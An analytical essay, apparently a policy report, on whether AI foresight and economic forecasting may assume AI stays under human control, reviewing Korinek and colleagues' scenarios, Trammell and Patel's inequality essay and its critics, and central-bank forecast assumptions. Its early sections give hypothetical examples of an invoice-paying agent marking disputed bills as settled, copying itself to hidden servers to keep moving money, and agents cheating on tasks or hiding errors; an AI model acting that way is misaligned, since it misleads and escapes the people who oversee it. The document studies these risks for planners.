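# Whether AI foresight may assume that AI stays under human control

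## What it means to hold AI controllability fixed

A foresight exercise is organised work that describes possible futures to help someone make a decision. A finance ministry runs one when it models how automation would affect tax revenue, and a security agency runs one when its staff act out a cyberattack. Exercises about advanced AI mostly cover how capable the technology will become and how that will affect jobs, growth or the balance of power between states. Many take for granted that AI systems will do what people intend, and that people can correct or stop the systems when they don't. Such exercises hold controllability fixed. Some practitioners regard this as an ordinary simplification, no worse than keeping interest rates constant in an economic forecast, while others think it hides a bias that determines the result.

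### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Climate research has a clear vocabulary for such work. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate science panel, defines a projection as any description of the future and the path leading to it. A projection becomes a forecast once somebody calls it the most likely one. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. "Unemployment will be 5 percent in 2030" is a forecast. "If firms adopt AI at this year's pace, unemployment will be 5 percent in 2030" is a projection, and a scenario would add who adopts AI, who objects, and how the government responds. Most exercises also need a baseline, a reference path against which to compare other paths or policies.

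Scenarios usually come without probabilities. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* mentions a proposal to use a separate term, between "scenario" and "forecast", for those that have them. An author who writes a scenario in which people keep control of AI is therefore not predicting that they will. But a reader who has to spend money based on that scenario still needs some idea of how likely people are to keep control, which a scenario usually doesn't provide.

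Every foresight exercise leaves out most of the world. The essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks) describes economic reasoning as reducing reality to about ten numbers and a few equations, with all the hard thinking in the choice of what to keep. Each uncertain factor with two possible values doubles the number of scenarios, so six factors give 64 and seven give 128, which is more than any minister will read. Omitting a factor is therefore a fair criticism of an exercise only if it was the wrong one to omit or the exercise didn't disclose the omission.

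### Control, alignment and how they fail

Take an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and suppose that it pays a firm's invoices.

Controllability is the extent to which people can direct, correct and stop AI systems. The invoice agent is controllable if the accountant can lower its spending limit, reverse a payment and switch it off. Alignment concerns what the system tends to do. An aligned agent pays the bills that the firm owes and no others, even when nobody checks. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. If the firm trained the agent to keep the backlog short, the agent might learn to mark disputed invoices as settled. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. The firm would lose control if, for example, the agent copied itself to servers that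 the firm could not find and kept moving money from there.

Misalignment by itself can be harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, but nobody lost control of the agent. A firm can likewise run a misaligned agent for years if its staff catch the errors.

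The same review names three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The review sets aside the slower, "passive" case, in which people's control erodes as they come to rely on AI for more decisions. Since loss of control requires all three conditions, an exercise in which control never fails implies that at least one is missing in every year of every scenario, and a reviewer can check which. Exercises about advanced AI often stipulate high capability and wide deployment because they are meant to study those things. The capability condition may still fail, since skill at office work is not the same as skill at evading oversight. If it doesn't fail, the assumption of continued control depends on AI systems lacking the propensity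 to undermine it and on whatever safeguards people maintain. How plausible it is that they lack this propensity depends on alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make capable AI systems reliably pursue intended aims.

### Four ways to treat controllability

An exercise can vary controllability, fix it and say so, leave it out and say so, or leave it out silently.

A foresight study varies AI controllability when people keep control in some of its futures but not in others. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this, and includes whether AI will remain controllable under one of its six critical uncertainties (factors judged both important and highly uncertain). Economists can vary controllability too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) works through growth scenarios that include an AI takeover and human extinction ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability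 of an AI catastrophe).

An author who holds AI controllability fixed assumes a particular level of human control and states that assumption. *Alignment is not all you need* assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem and asks who would then hold power. The assumption is legitimate here because the essay argues that serious problems would remain even if it were true.

Saying that a paper leaves out controllability is weaker than stating an assumption about it, because readers learn that the subject is absent but not what the results presuppose about it. If the paper leaves it out without saying so, readers may not even notice it is missing. An economics professor, commenting on the post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, described colleagues who typically think, "by an unspoken assumption", that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another commenter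 replied that economists ignore AI coups because they don't expect AI to have the capabilities or dispositions for one. Either commenter could be right about a particular author, but if the author doesn't mention controllability, readers can't tell whether leaving it out was a considered judgement or an oversight.

The last three treatments can produce the same figures. A reviewer has to read the text around a table of unemployment rates to tell whether its author held controllability fixed, mentioned leaving it out, or never thought of it.

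### An omission that its authors disclosed

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute at the AI developer Anthropic, is a good example. It models the US economy to 2030 as a large collection of tasks. AI can take over a task or help a worker with it, and the main inputs are how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it for them, and how much it raises productivity on each. The paper compares three scenarios, each with different settings for these inputs, with a baseline economy without AI.

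| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work that AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

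The 30 percent in the extreme column comes from assuming that AI can affect half of all tasks and that firms use it for 60 percent of those. The GDP figures compare each scenario with the no-AI baseline, not with today's GDP. With 2024 GDP set at 100, GDP reaches 149.3 in the extreme scenario and 112.7 without AI, a difference of about 32 percent.

The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and calls them "not predictions". It acknowledges leaving out catastrophic risks, political economy, business cycles and financial disruption, all of which "could be important in any of our scenarios". The caveat appears in the introduction, and Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) quoted the version from the public website.

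The model has no variable for control, but its equations imply that AI stays under control. Labour or capital performs each task, whichever is cheaper, and AI counts as capital. Capital does the tasks that firms give it, at an assumed productivity, and its owners receive the income. An AI system in the model cannot pursue other ends or keep the income. The 32.4 percent figure is therefore for an economy in which control holds.

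Holding controllability fixed probably matters little in the modest scenario, where AI touches one task in 25 and a person still works alongside it on half of that work. It matters most in the extreme scenario, which has the most striking GDP figure, because AI capability and deployment are both very high there. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the model, that scenario would likely require AI that recursively improves itself, and AI would do nearly all of the knowledge work autonomously. The public version concludes that the main challenge in this scenario is sharing the benefits broadly. The model shows that distribution would be a bigger problem than growth, but it can't compare distribution with keeping control, because it leaves control out.

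The term "catastrophic risks" is also vague. It could cover an engineered pandemic as well as loss of control, and it doesn't clearly cover everyday misalignment, such as agents that cheat on the tasks firms give them, which would reduce the productivity gains without causing a catastrophe.

### The dispute

Assuming that AI stays under human control is more defensible than critics sometimes allow. A labour ministry that asks how many clerks will need retraining by 2030 can use the answer only if ministries still govern and clerks still look for work. For this question, its analysts lose little by studying only futures where that is true. A commenter on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, who has a master's degree in economics, argued bluntly that modelling the economy would be pointless if AI systems owned property and could trivially reshape what people want. Another commenter,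 in an exchange about Philip Trammell's "Capital in the 22nd Century", thought a short disclaimer about alignment and institutions would be enough.

The assumption that AI stays under human control may also be true. *Senses of alignment by default* sets out the view that commercial incentives will keep firms from deploying dangerously misaligned systems, because such systems would harm customers and the firms themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives evidence that capabilities that could undermine control are growing but are still insufficient for a loss of control. This evidence supports the assumption more strongly for a foresight exercise about the next year or two than for one about the systems in the extreme scenario.

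Critics answer that AI capability may affect human control, so an analyst who raises capability from one scenario to the next while holding control constant is leaving out a possible effect of that change. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* accepts either including every consideration that could flip the result or studying a narrow question with clearly marked assumptions. It objects when an author or readers present the narrow study as the broad one. The essay tells economists, "You're assuming answers to questions you haven't asked". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises planners to guard against anchoring on comfortable futures that merely seem probable.

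The essay gives an example in which an analysis takes the usual view on ten considerations, each of which could change the result, and the usual view has a 60 percent chance of being right each time. If the ten are independent, the chance that the usual view is right on all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. If the usual view were either right on all ten or wrong on all ten, the analysis would still apply in 60 percent of worlds. An exercise that assumed only control would lose at most 40 percent of worlds on these figures. This compounding matters most when "AI stays under control" stands for several assumptions: that systems obey, that owners keep their property, and that courts still function.

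Both camps accept narrow, clearly labeled studies. They disagree about how much the label must cover and whether anyone may base policy on such a study alone.

### Three arguments for leaving control out

People who leave loss of control out of an exercise mostly rely on one of three arguments. One is that economists should model the economy and let specialists worry about control. Some agencies are responsible for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) contrasts the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The paper adds that overestimating the risk of losing control could draw regulators away from more immediate and measurable harms. In October 2025 the head of Britain's MI5 named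 AI that evades human control as a potential future risk, according to the House of Lords Library.

The second argument is decision relevance. A foresight exercise is meant to inform a choice, so it may leave out any factor that would not change that choice. Whether loss of control can be left out therefore depends on the choice. It may well make no difference to a retraining budget, but *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that it does matter to the decision whether to build transformative AI at all. In its analysis, a planner with a realistic aversion to risk, acting for everyone's welfare, would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

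The third argument is based on how little experts agree about the difficulty of alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others take human extinction seriously. An economist who picks a probability takes a side in a dispute that economics can't settle, so picking none seems more modest. But a reader who then treats the results as the expected future is in effect assuming that the probability is zero.

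### The order of the questions

A commissioner or reviewer does best to start by identifying the assumption, because people who skip that step tend to argue about different assumptions. The questions below come next.

1. What exactly does the exercise assume? "AI stays under control" could mean that systems obey their users, their developers or the public, and it could apply up to some level of capability or without limit.
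2. Can anyone choose the variable? A central bank sets its own interest rate. It is much less clear who sets controllability.
3. What else would have to be true if control held, and do the other numbers in the exercise allow for it?
4. How far do experts disagree about alignment difficulty, and does their disagreement favour leaving control out or varying it?
5. Would a plausible chance of loss of control change the decision?
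6. If another agency is supposed to cover loss of control, does it actually do the work, and do its findings come back to the people who decide?
7. Which of the four treatments fits the purpose, and where in the published exercise will a reader see it?

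## Stating exactly what is assumed

People can read the assumption "AI remains under human control" in different ways. Suppose a finance ministry includes it in a revenue projection for 2045. One official takes it to mean that AI agents will follow orders, and another that parliament will still be able to tax whoever owns the agents. If the agents follow orders but parliament can no longer collect the tax, the projection fails, even though the assumption was true as the first official read it.

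### Three meanings of control

"AI stays under human control" can mean at least three things. The narrowest is obedience, which means that each AI system does what its operator tells it. Correctability means that people can change what a system is doing, or shut it down, when something goes wrong. Collective control means that people in general keep power over the economy and the state. They own most of the wealth, choose governments, and can change the rules that AI systems work under.

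The invoice agent that marks disputed bills as settled is correctable as long as the accountant can switch it off, even though it isn't obedient. A system that balances an electricity grid could have the opposite problem. It might do exactly what its operator asks, but after twenty years of this no engineer would remember how to run the grid by hand, and shutting the system down would cut power to the hospitals.

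AI can be obedient and correctable even when collective control fails. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on inequality after full automation, mentions in passing that a ruling elite with an obedient robotic military can suppress a revolution without popular support. Suppose a general commands 100,000 armed drones that carry out every order and stop when the general tells them to. An engineer who tested the drones would find nothing wrong with them. But the general doesn't have to worry that drones will refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers might, so more obedient drones leave everyone else with less power.

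Collective control can also fail without anyone seizing power. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers a future in which AI does nearly all of today's paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. Those in power would then have less incentive to care about people, which would make slow AI catastrophes more likely. Even if every AI system followed its instructions, a government that gets its revenue from data centres could neglect its schools for decades with little harm to itself.

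Writing "aligned" instead of "controlled" doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Beren's Essay on Obedience and Alignment* divides proposals for what to align AI with into two camps. One camp wants systems that carry out every instruction and do nothing else. The other wants systems that embody a set of ethical values. The two kinds of system could behave in opposite ways in a coup. A drone with ethical values might disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and so protect collective control.

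The assumption a foresight exercise needs depends on its question. A labour ministry that wants to know how many clerks to retrain by 2030 needs to assume that office agents are obedient and correctable, and it can probably take collective control for granted over so few years. A study of who will own the world's wealth in 2125 depends mostly on the assumption of collective control, so stating only that AI systems follow instructions would leave out most of what it assumes.

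### Negligible, conditional or temporary

An author who has settled what the assumption claims still has to explain why a result that depends on it is worth having. Economists have argued about this for decades because their models contain many assumptions that nobody believes. Milton Friedman treated unrealistic assumptions as a strength, claiming that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) replied in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption, and that his claim is false of all three.

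A negligibility assumption is the claim that a factor exists but is too small to change the result. For controllability, an author might write: "Some AI agents will escape their operators' control before 2030, but this will change unemployment by less than our margin of error." To justify that, the author needs upper limits on how often control fails and how much each failure would change unemployment. For example, a 2 percent chance of an incident that adds five percentage points to unemployment would raise the expected rate by 0.1 points, which is small compared with the 0.7-point gap between the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. This calculation fails if the incident could kill everyone, because that outcome has no unemployment rate to include in the average.

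Uskali Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refined the idea by separating negligible effects from undetectable ones. If today's employment statistics show no trace of AI systems escaping control, the effect has been undetectable so far, but it may not be negligible in 2030. Mäki added joint negligibility, which concerns several factors taken together. If five everyday failures, such as agents that cheat on tasks or hide their errors, each took 0.3 percent off GDP, an author could fairly call any one of them negligible. Together they would take off about 1.5 percent, nearly all of the 1.6 percent that AI adds in the modest scenario.

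A domain assumption is the claim that a result holds only where a stated condition is met. An author who assumes controllability in this way might write, "These figures apply only to an economy in which people own the AI systems and receive what the systems earn." The author has to show that the result follows in such an economy and describe the condition well enough for readers to tell whether a given future meets it, but doesn't have to show that such an economy is likely. A reader who wants to act on the figures therefore needs a separate estimate of how likely the condition is.

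*Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks 2005) gives an example of limiting an analysis to the domain where its assumption applies. In 1957 Robert Solow measured US productivity growth assuming constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. He left farming out of the data, partly because the assumption fitted it badly. An AI foresight exercise could likewise stop at the year, or the level of capability, beyond which its author no longer trusts the assumption that AI stays under human control.

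A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification that the author will relax at a later step: "We first work out growth with control held fixed, and then let control depend on how much people spend on oversight." The later step justifies the simplification. In *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) describes a paper that shows what such a step could look like. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", by researchers with MIT, WashU and UCLA, studies an economy in which machines do most of the work. Whether people can control that economy and benefit from it depends on how much of their effort goes into monitoring and verifying what the machines do. Control is then an outcome of the model. A false first step does little harm if the author later corrects it, and Mäki accepts Musgrave's case against Friedman for every kind of assumption except heuristic ones.

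Hindriks would replace heuristic assumptions with a broader category, tractability assumptions. Authors make these because they can't solve a problem, or can't solve it efficiently, without them, and may have no later step in mind. Solow's method needed marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which statistical agencies don't report. Price equals marginal cost under perfect competition, so Solow assumed perfect competition and used prices.

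Such an assumption can affect the results. Solow's formula for productivity growth takes the growth of output per unit of capital and subtracts the growth of labour per unit of capital, weighted by labour's share of income. If both ratios grow by 4 percent in a boom and labour's share is 60 percent, productivity growth is 4 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 percent. The economist Robert Hall later dropped the assumption of perfect competition. If firms charge 1.25 times marginal cost, the weight becomes 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, and productivity growth is only 4 − 0.75 × 4 = 1 percent. The other 0.6 points came from assuming perfect competition. Hall argued that this explained why measured productivity rose in booms.

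Holding control fixed could distort an AI projection in a similar way. If people have to check an AI system's work before a firm can rely on it, a projection that leaves out the checkers will overstate the gain from AI.

An author who assumes human control for the sake of tractability should also show that the problem is too hard to model when control is a variable. That claim is hard to defend for models of economic growth, since *The Economics of p(doom)* includes an AI takeover in its growth scenarios. It is more plausible for a detailed model of several hundred occupations.

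Two authors can make the same assumption for different reasons. Hall assumed that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random deviations, because Hall thought productivity shocks had little to do with booms and recessions. Economists who blame recessions on such shocks could accept the assumption only as a convenience, if at all. Similarly, an economist who finds loss of control implausible and one who fears it could both assume it never happens and publish identical tables of GDP growth. Hindriks therefore treats "negligible" and "needed for tractability" as second-order assumptions, which give the reason for a first-order assumption such as "AI systems never act against their owners". Readers need to know both the first-order assumption and the reason for it. A scoping assumption provides neither, because it is only a statement that the exercise leaves out loss of control.

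If an author doesn't write down the reason for assuming that AI stays under human control, that reason can change later. Musgrave conjectured that under criticism a negligibility assumption may turn into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one, without anyone noticing. For example, an author might publish a forecast of 15 percent growth in the belief that loss of control is too unlikely to matter. When critics object, the author replies that the forecast was only meant for worlds in which control holds. When they ask how likely those worlds are, the author calls the forecast a first step towards a fuller model. The headline figure is still 15 percent, but the author no longer defends it as a forecast of what will happen.

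### The argument of "Capital in the 22nd Century"

The reaction to the essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel shows what happens when writers don't state their premises about control. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital, such as hammers, loses value when there aren't enough people to use it, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. This limited inequality from this source. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent.

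Under full automation, robots would need no human workers, so they would stay useful however many there were. The return on them wouldn't collapse, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital would rise towards 100 percent. Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, US income before redistribution is at 0.42, wealth is at 0.75, and the ownership of public stocks is probably well over 0.9.

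If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate, and there were no shocks to wealth, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise above 0.95, because the wealthiest will probably save more and earn higher returns. Poor countries would also stop catching up, since they have grown quickly by putting underused labour to work. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on income from capital, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

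The authors limit these claims in the introduction. They don't say when AGI will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards, or try to combine their argument with every other thought about AGI. They want "just to explore what follows" from Piketty's model in a world where AI makes growth depend on capital. In Musgrave's terms, that is a domain assumption, but it includes no condition about control. The main text doesn't mention alignment, and the notes deal with matters such as Gini estimates, depreciation and tax rates. In January 2026 they added a definition of "full automation" and a survey of AI researchers' timelines, but no condition about whether AI systems obey their owners.

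Trammell and Patel do discuss collective control, in a passage on democracy. Some scholars argue that industrialisation spread democracy by giving workers economic power, so workers who lost that power would lose political power too. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may stay widespread after people's labour has lost its value. They warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default, but think that people could preserve it with some imagination.

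The essay takes obedience for granted. The military in its example obeys its masters, and the entrepreneurs of the future are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". So the essay treats one of the three meanings of control as an open question and assumes another without saying so.

### The premises that critics supplied

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, replied within days with a list of what the argument needs. Four of the premises came from the essay: AI locks in a stable world in which wealth passes to descendants, capital earns high returns, AI and robots fully replace labour, and governments don't redistribute much. Mowshowitz marked four more as implicit:

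- The universe continues to support humanity, and people thrive in it.
- People remain the main holders of capital.
- People still control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI systems far outthink them.
- Private property claims hold indefinitely, however large they become.

The essay's tax proposals add a fifth, a working human government that can actually collect the taxes.

Mowshowitz agrees that inequality grows without bound if these premises hold, and calls the step "basic math", but objects to the premises. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, the best investors will be AI systems and they will end up with the capital, while if the law forbids it, they will find it hard to do business at all. Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it odd that AI could become so capable and "still be controlled by humans" under the property laws of 2025. The economist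 Brian Albrecht was more sympathetic. He admitted he had no good intuition for what will happen across galaxies in a thousand years, so he thought it reasonable to build up from the basics.

The implicit premises mostly describe collective control, and none of them is that AI systems follow instructions. Mowshowitz doubts that solving alignment would secure such control, and sees no path to the world the essay describes even if alignment is solved in every sense. Mowshowitz says so, then accepts the premises for the sake of argument and discusses wealth taxes. Trammell and Patel could have done the same in half a page.

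A commenter on the essay disputes its passage on democracy, arguing that engineered diseases endanger people but do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the commenter adds, it would give such a state a reason to want fewer people around. The commenter also predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because AI systems will know far more than people about which new firms to invest in. The commenter doesn't put a date on these predictions, but the essay's conclusion about which families end up rich depends on their being wrong.

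In February 2026 Jan Kulveit made the complaint in general form in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which cites Trammell's essay as an example. Kulveit accepts narrow studies that are clearly labelled as narrow but not those presented as broad, and adds that authors seldom move openly from the narrow claim to the broad one. They can defend the careful version when challenged, while summaries and tweets give a much broader conclusion without the hedges.

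Trammell and Patel's introduction meets Kulveit's standard, apart from the missing premises. But in their subtitle they call Piketty "probably right about the future", and they write of the world he describes that "we will wake up in it one day". They also advise readers who want a lasting share of the world's wealth to start accumulating capital as early as possible. That advice is sound only if human property claims survive, a premise the essay never states.

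### Whether one sentence would have been enough

A commenter on Kulveit's post thought the criticism was too sweeping because many predictions about AI don't depend on who controls it. GDP could still grow explosively, and labour's share of income could still shrink, even if AI systems had their own goals and made their own purchases. The commenter agreed that Trammell should have stated two assumptions, a great solution to alignment and the survival of today's law and markets, but saw no need to list ten.

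Kulveit answered that anyone discussing distribution has to say "aligned to what/whom". In Kulveit's example, a wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge of it, because human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation keeps the intellectual property it creates and reinvests the proceeds. The systems do what the founder asked, so they aren't misaligned in the usual sense. But no person receives the income or has any say over it, not even the founder, if they have second thoughts.

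Suppose such foundations start with 1 percent of all capital and people own the other 99 percent. Capital earns 30 percent a year, consistent with the very high interest rates that Trammell and Patel expect. The foundations reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 30 percent a year. People spend a third of their return, so theirs grows by 20 percent. The ratio of the foundations' capital to people's capital therefore rises by a factor of 1.30/1.20, or about 1.083, every year. The foundations own half of all capital after about 57 years and 97 percent after a century. This happens without anyone breaking a law or any system disobeying an instruction. People are far richer in absolute terms, and some may not mind. But a study of how wealth is divided among human families would cover only the 3 percent of capital that people still own.

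The commenter conceded that alignment is more complicated than a single condition, but pointed out that AI systems could just as well invest on behalf of people. That would take only enough alignment to ensure that an AI system hands over the money it earns. This reply works for a pension fund, which has members to pay, but not for the foundation, which has no human beneficiary. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly, and they add that AI systems may be easier than people to bind to a policy. Kulveit's example therefore follows naturally from their own argument.

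So Kulveit is right about this essay, though not because one sentence is too short. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, which discusses a similar argument about permanent inequality, states the condition in a single clause, "if humankind survives the Singularity". The clause is a warning about extinction, but it covers only the first of Mowshowitz's implicit premises.

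The commenter on Kulveit's post had also wanted clear examples of models whose conclusions fail. Kulveit thought it easier to point to people who don't make these mistakes, and gave the economist Anton Korinek as the central example. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek lists risk and alignment under "the ugly" despite admitting to not having much to say about them. Korinek also warns that the economy doesn't need people and could run perfectly well for the machines alone. In these few sentences, Korinek tells the audience that collective control is in question. Trammell and Patel might have needed only one sentence, saying that people continue to own the capital, receive its income and govern the state.

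### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit's case against leaving such premises out rests partly on a 0.6 percent chance that ten independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely, all hold. The multiplication is correct, but assumptions about AI are poorly described as independent. Human ownership, property law and democratic taxation would probably fail together if AI systems seized power, and each would be more likely to last if people kept control.

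A simple model shows the difference this makes. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the world is favourable, meaning that people keep AI under control. Each of the ten assumptions holds with probability *a* in a favourable world and *b* in an unfavourable one. Each assumption keeps Kulveit's overall probability of 60 percent if 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 0.6. Within each kind of world the assumptions are independent, so the chance that all ten hold is 0.6*a*^10 + 0.4*b*^10.

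| Chance that each assumption holds in a favourable world | Chance in an unfavourable world | Correlation between any two assumptions | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.25 | 6.4% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.56 | 20.9% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 0.77 | 35.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 60% |

A correlation of only 0.25 makes the analysis about ten times as likely to apply. Even at 0.56, it does not apply in nearly four out of five worlds. Correlation therefore invalidates the figure of 0.6 percent but not Kulveit's warning.

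The count of ten is also somewhat arbitrary, because an author can split one assumption into two or merge two into one. It is safer to take the assumptions in order and ask how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. For example, if the first of Mowshowitz's four implicit premises, that people survive and thrive, has a 60 percent chance, and each later premise has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, then all four hold in about 44 percent of worlds (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Treating the premises as independent, at 60 percent each, would give 13 percent.

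Suppose a critic accepts all of these numbers except one, and thinks people have only a 10 percent chance of remaining the main holders of capital even if they thrive. The result falls from 44 percent to about 5 percent. The two sides would do better to argue about that number than about how many assumptions there are. Kulveit put the central assumptions of Trammell's essay at roughly one chance in a hundred. That figure could come from ten independent assumptions at 63 percent each, or from just two at 10 percent each.

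Another problem with "holds in 0.6 percent of worlds" is that a conclusion can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, because each of Kulveit's ten considerations can flip the result. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each mistaken assumption reverses it, so that two mistakes cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be true, the number of mistakes is even almost exactly half the time, so the answer is right about half the time. The analysis is then no better than a coin flip, but a reader who concluded that the opposite answer was 99.4 percent likely would be badly wrong.

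Assumptions can also conflict, which makes them less likely to hold together than if they were independent. Three assumptions with a 60 percent chance each may be impossible to satisfy together. Kulveit gives an example from labour economics, where some economists assume that people will keep their jobs through comparative advantage. On this view, even if an AI system is better at everything, its time is worth more elsewhere, so some work is left for people. The same economists assume that AI is a form of capital that firms can copy. But a firm that can start another copy doesn't have to take the AI system away from other work, so the most it would pay a person is roughly what the extra copy costs to run. Kulveit thinks this could be one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum wage is $10. An exercise contains the same kind of conflict if it assumes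 that AI does all the difficult thinking in a firm and that the firm's human staff still check every decision.

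## Comparing controllability with a fixed policy variable

Authors who hold AI controllability fixed often defend the choice by comparing it with an interest rate. Central banks publish inflation forecasts that assume a particular path for interest rates, and people use them even though everyone knows that rates may turn out differently. On this view, an economist may equally well assume that AI stays under human control. Central bankers have argued about their own assumption for more than twenty years, and their arguments help show when fixing a variable is harmless.

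### Three ways to assume an interest rate

The Bank of England aims for inflation of 2 percent. When its Monetary Policy Committee raises the interest rate, borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. Much of this takes a year or more, so the committee needs a forecast of inflation about two years ahead. But inflation in two years also depends on the rates the committee will set in the meantime, so the forecasters have to make an assumption about them.

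Goodhart (2005), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, compared three assumptions that a forecast can make about the future interest rate. Forecasters can hold the rate at today's level, or they can use the path that financial markets expect, which they work out from the prices of loans of different lengths. The third option is for the committee to choose its own path.

Until May 2004, the Bank of England gave most weight to forecasts that assumed a constant interest rate. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, thought this assumption imposed a useful discipline. Suppose the rate was 4 percent, and a forecast that kept it there showed inflation of 2.6 percent in two years. The committee disliked publishing forecasts that missed the target, so it would have had to raise the rate at once. If the forecasters could have assumed a rise the following year, the forecast could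 have shown 2 percent and the committee could have waited. Goodhart blamed the persistent inflation of earlier decades mainly on policymakers who did "too little, too late".

A constant rate is often a weak assumption because nobody expects it. In early 2004 the Bank was signalling that rates would rise while publishing forecasts that held them constant. Woodford (2007), in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, found that anyone who believed the inflation figures in the February 2004 forecast had reason to doubt that the rate would stay constant. With the rate held at 4 percent, forecast inflation reached the 2 percent target after eight quarters and then kept rising. A similar forecast made a year later would therefore have shown inflation above the target in its second year, giving the committee grounds to raise the rate.

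In August 2004 the Bank started to emphasise the market path instead. Goodhart saw why this could look like "a brilliant compromise", because the path was more believable and the committee didn't have to agree on it or commit itself to anything. But relying on it is circular, because markets try to guess what the committee will do and the committee then uses their guess to help it decide.

Goodhart quotes a further objection from Woodford. Suppose markets expect a rate of about 4 percent, and the forecast on that path shows inflation of 3 percent in two years. If the committee changes only this month's rate and assumes that later rates follow the market path, it would need an extreme increase this month to bring inflation down by a full point two years later. Raising the whole path would make more sense, but the committee would then need its own view of future rates, which it hoped to avoid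 by using the market's.

Woodford preferred the remaining option, an interest-rate path that the central bank chooses itself, as the central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden do. Goodhart doubted that this would suit a committee. Members who find it hard to agree on one rate until the next meeting would have to agree on a rate for every quarter of the next two years, and the public might take the result as a promise. The economist Lars Svensson answered that such problems had been rare in New Zealand.

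### How much the choice affects accuracy

Goodhart also checked how well the market path had predicted the Bank's interest rate between late 1992 and late 2004. The path derived from government bonds did better than assuming no change for about a year ahead, and worse beyond that. In Goodhart's simplest regression, the change that markets expected explained a third of the variation in the actual change two quarters ahead, and none of it eight quarters ahead. Since the committee cared most about inflation in seven or eight quarters' time, Goodhart did not think accuracy justified the switch to the market path. One alternative was to use the market path for two or three quarters and then a simpler assumption, such as a constant rate.

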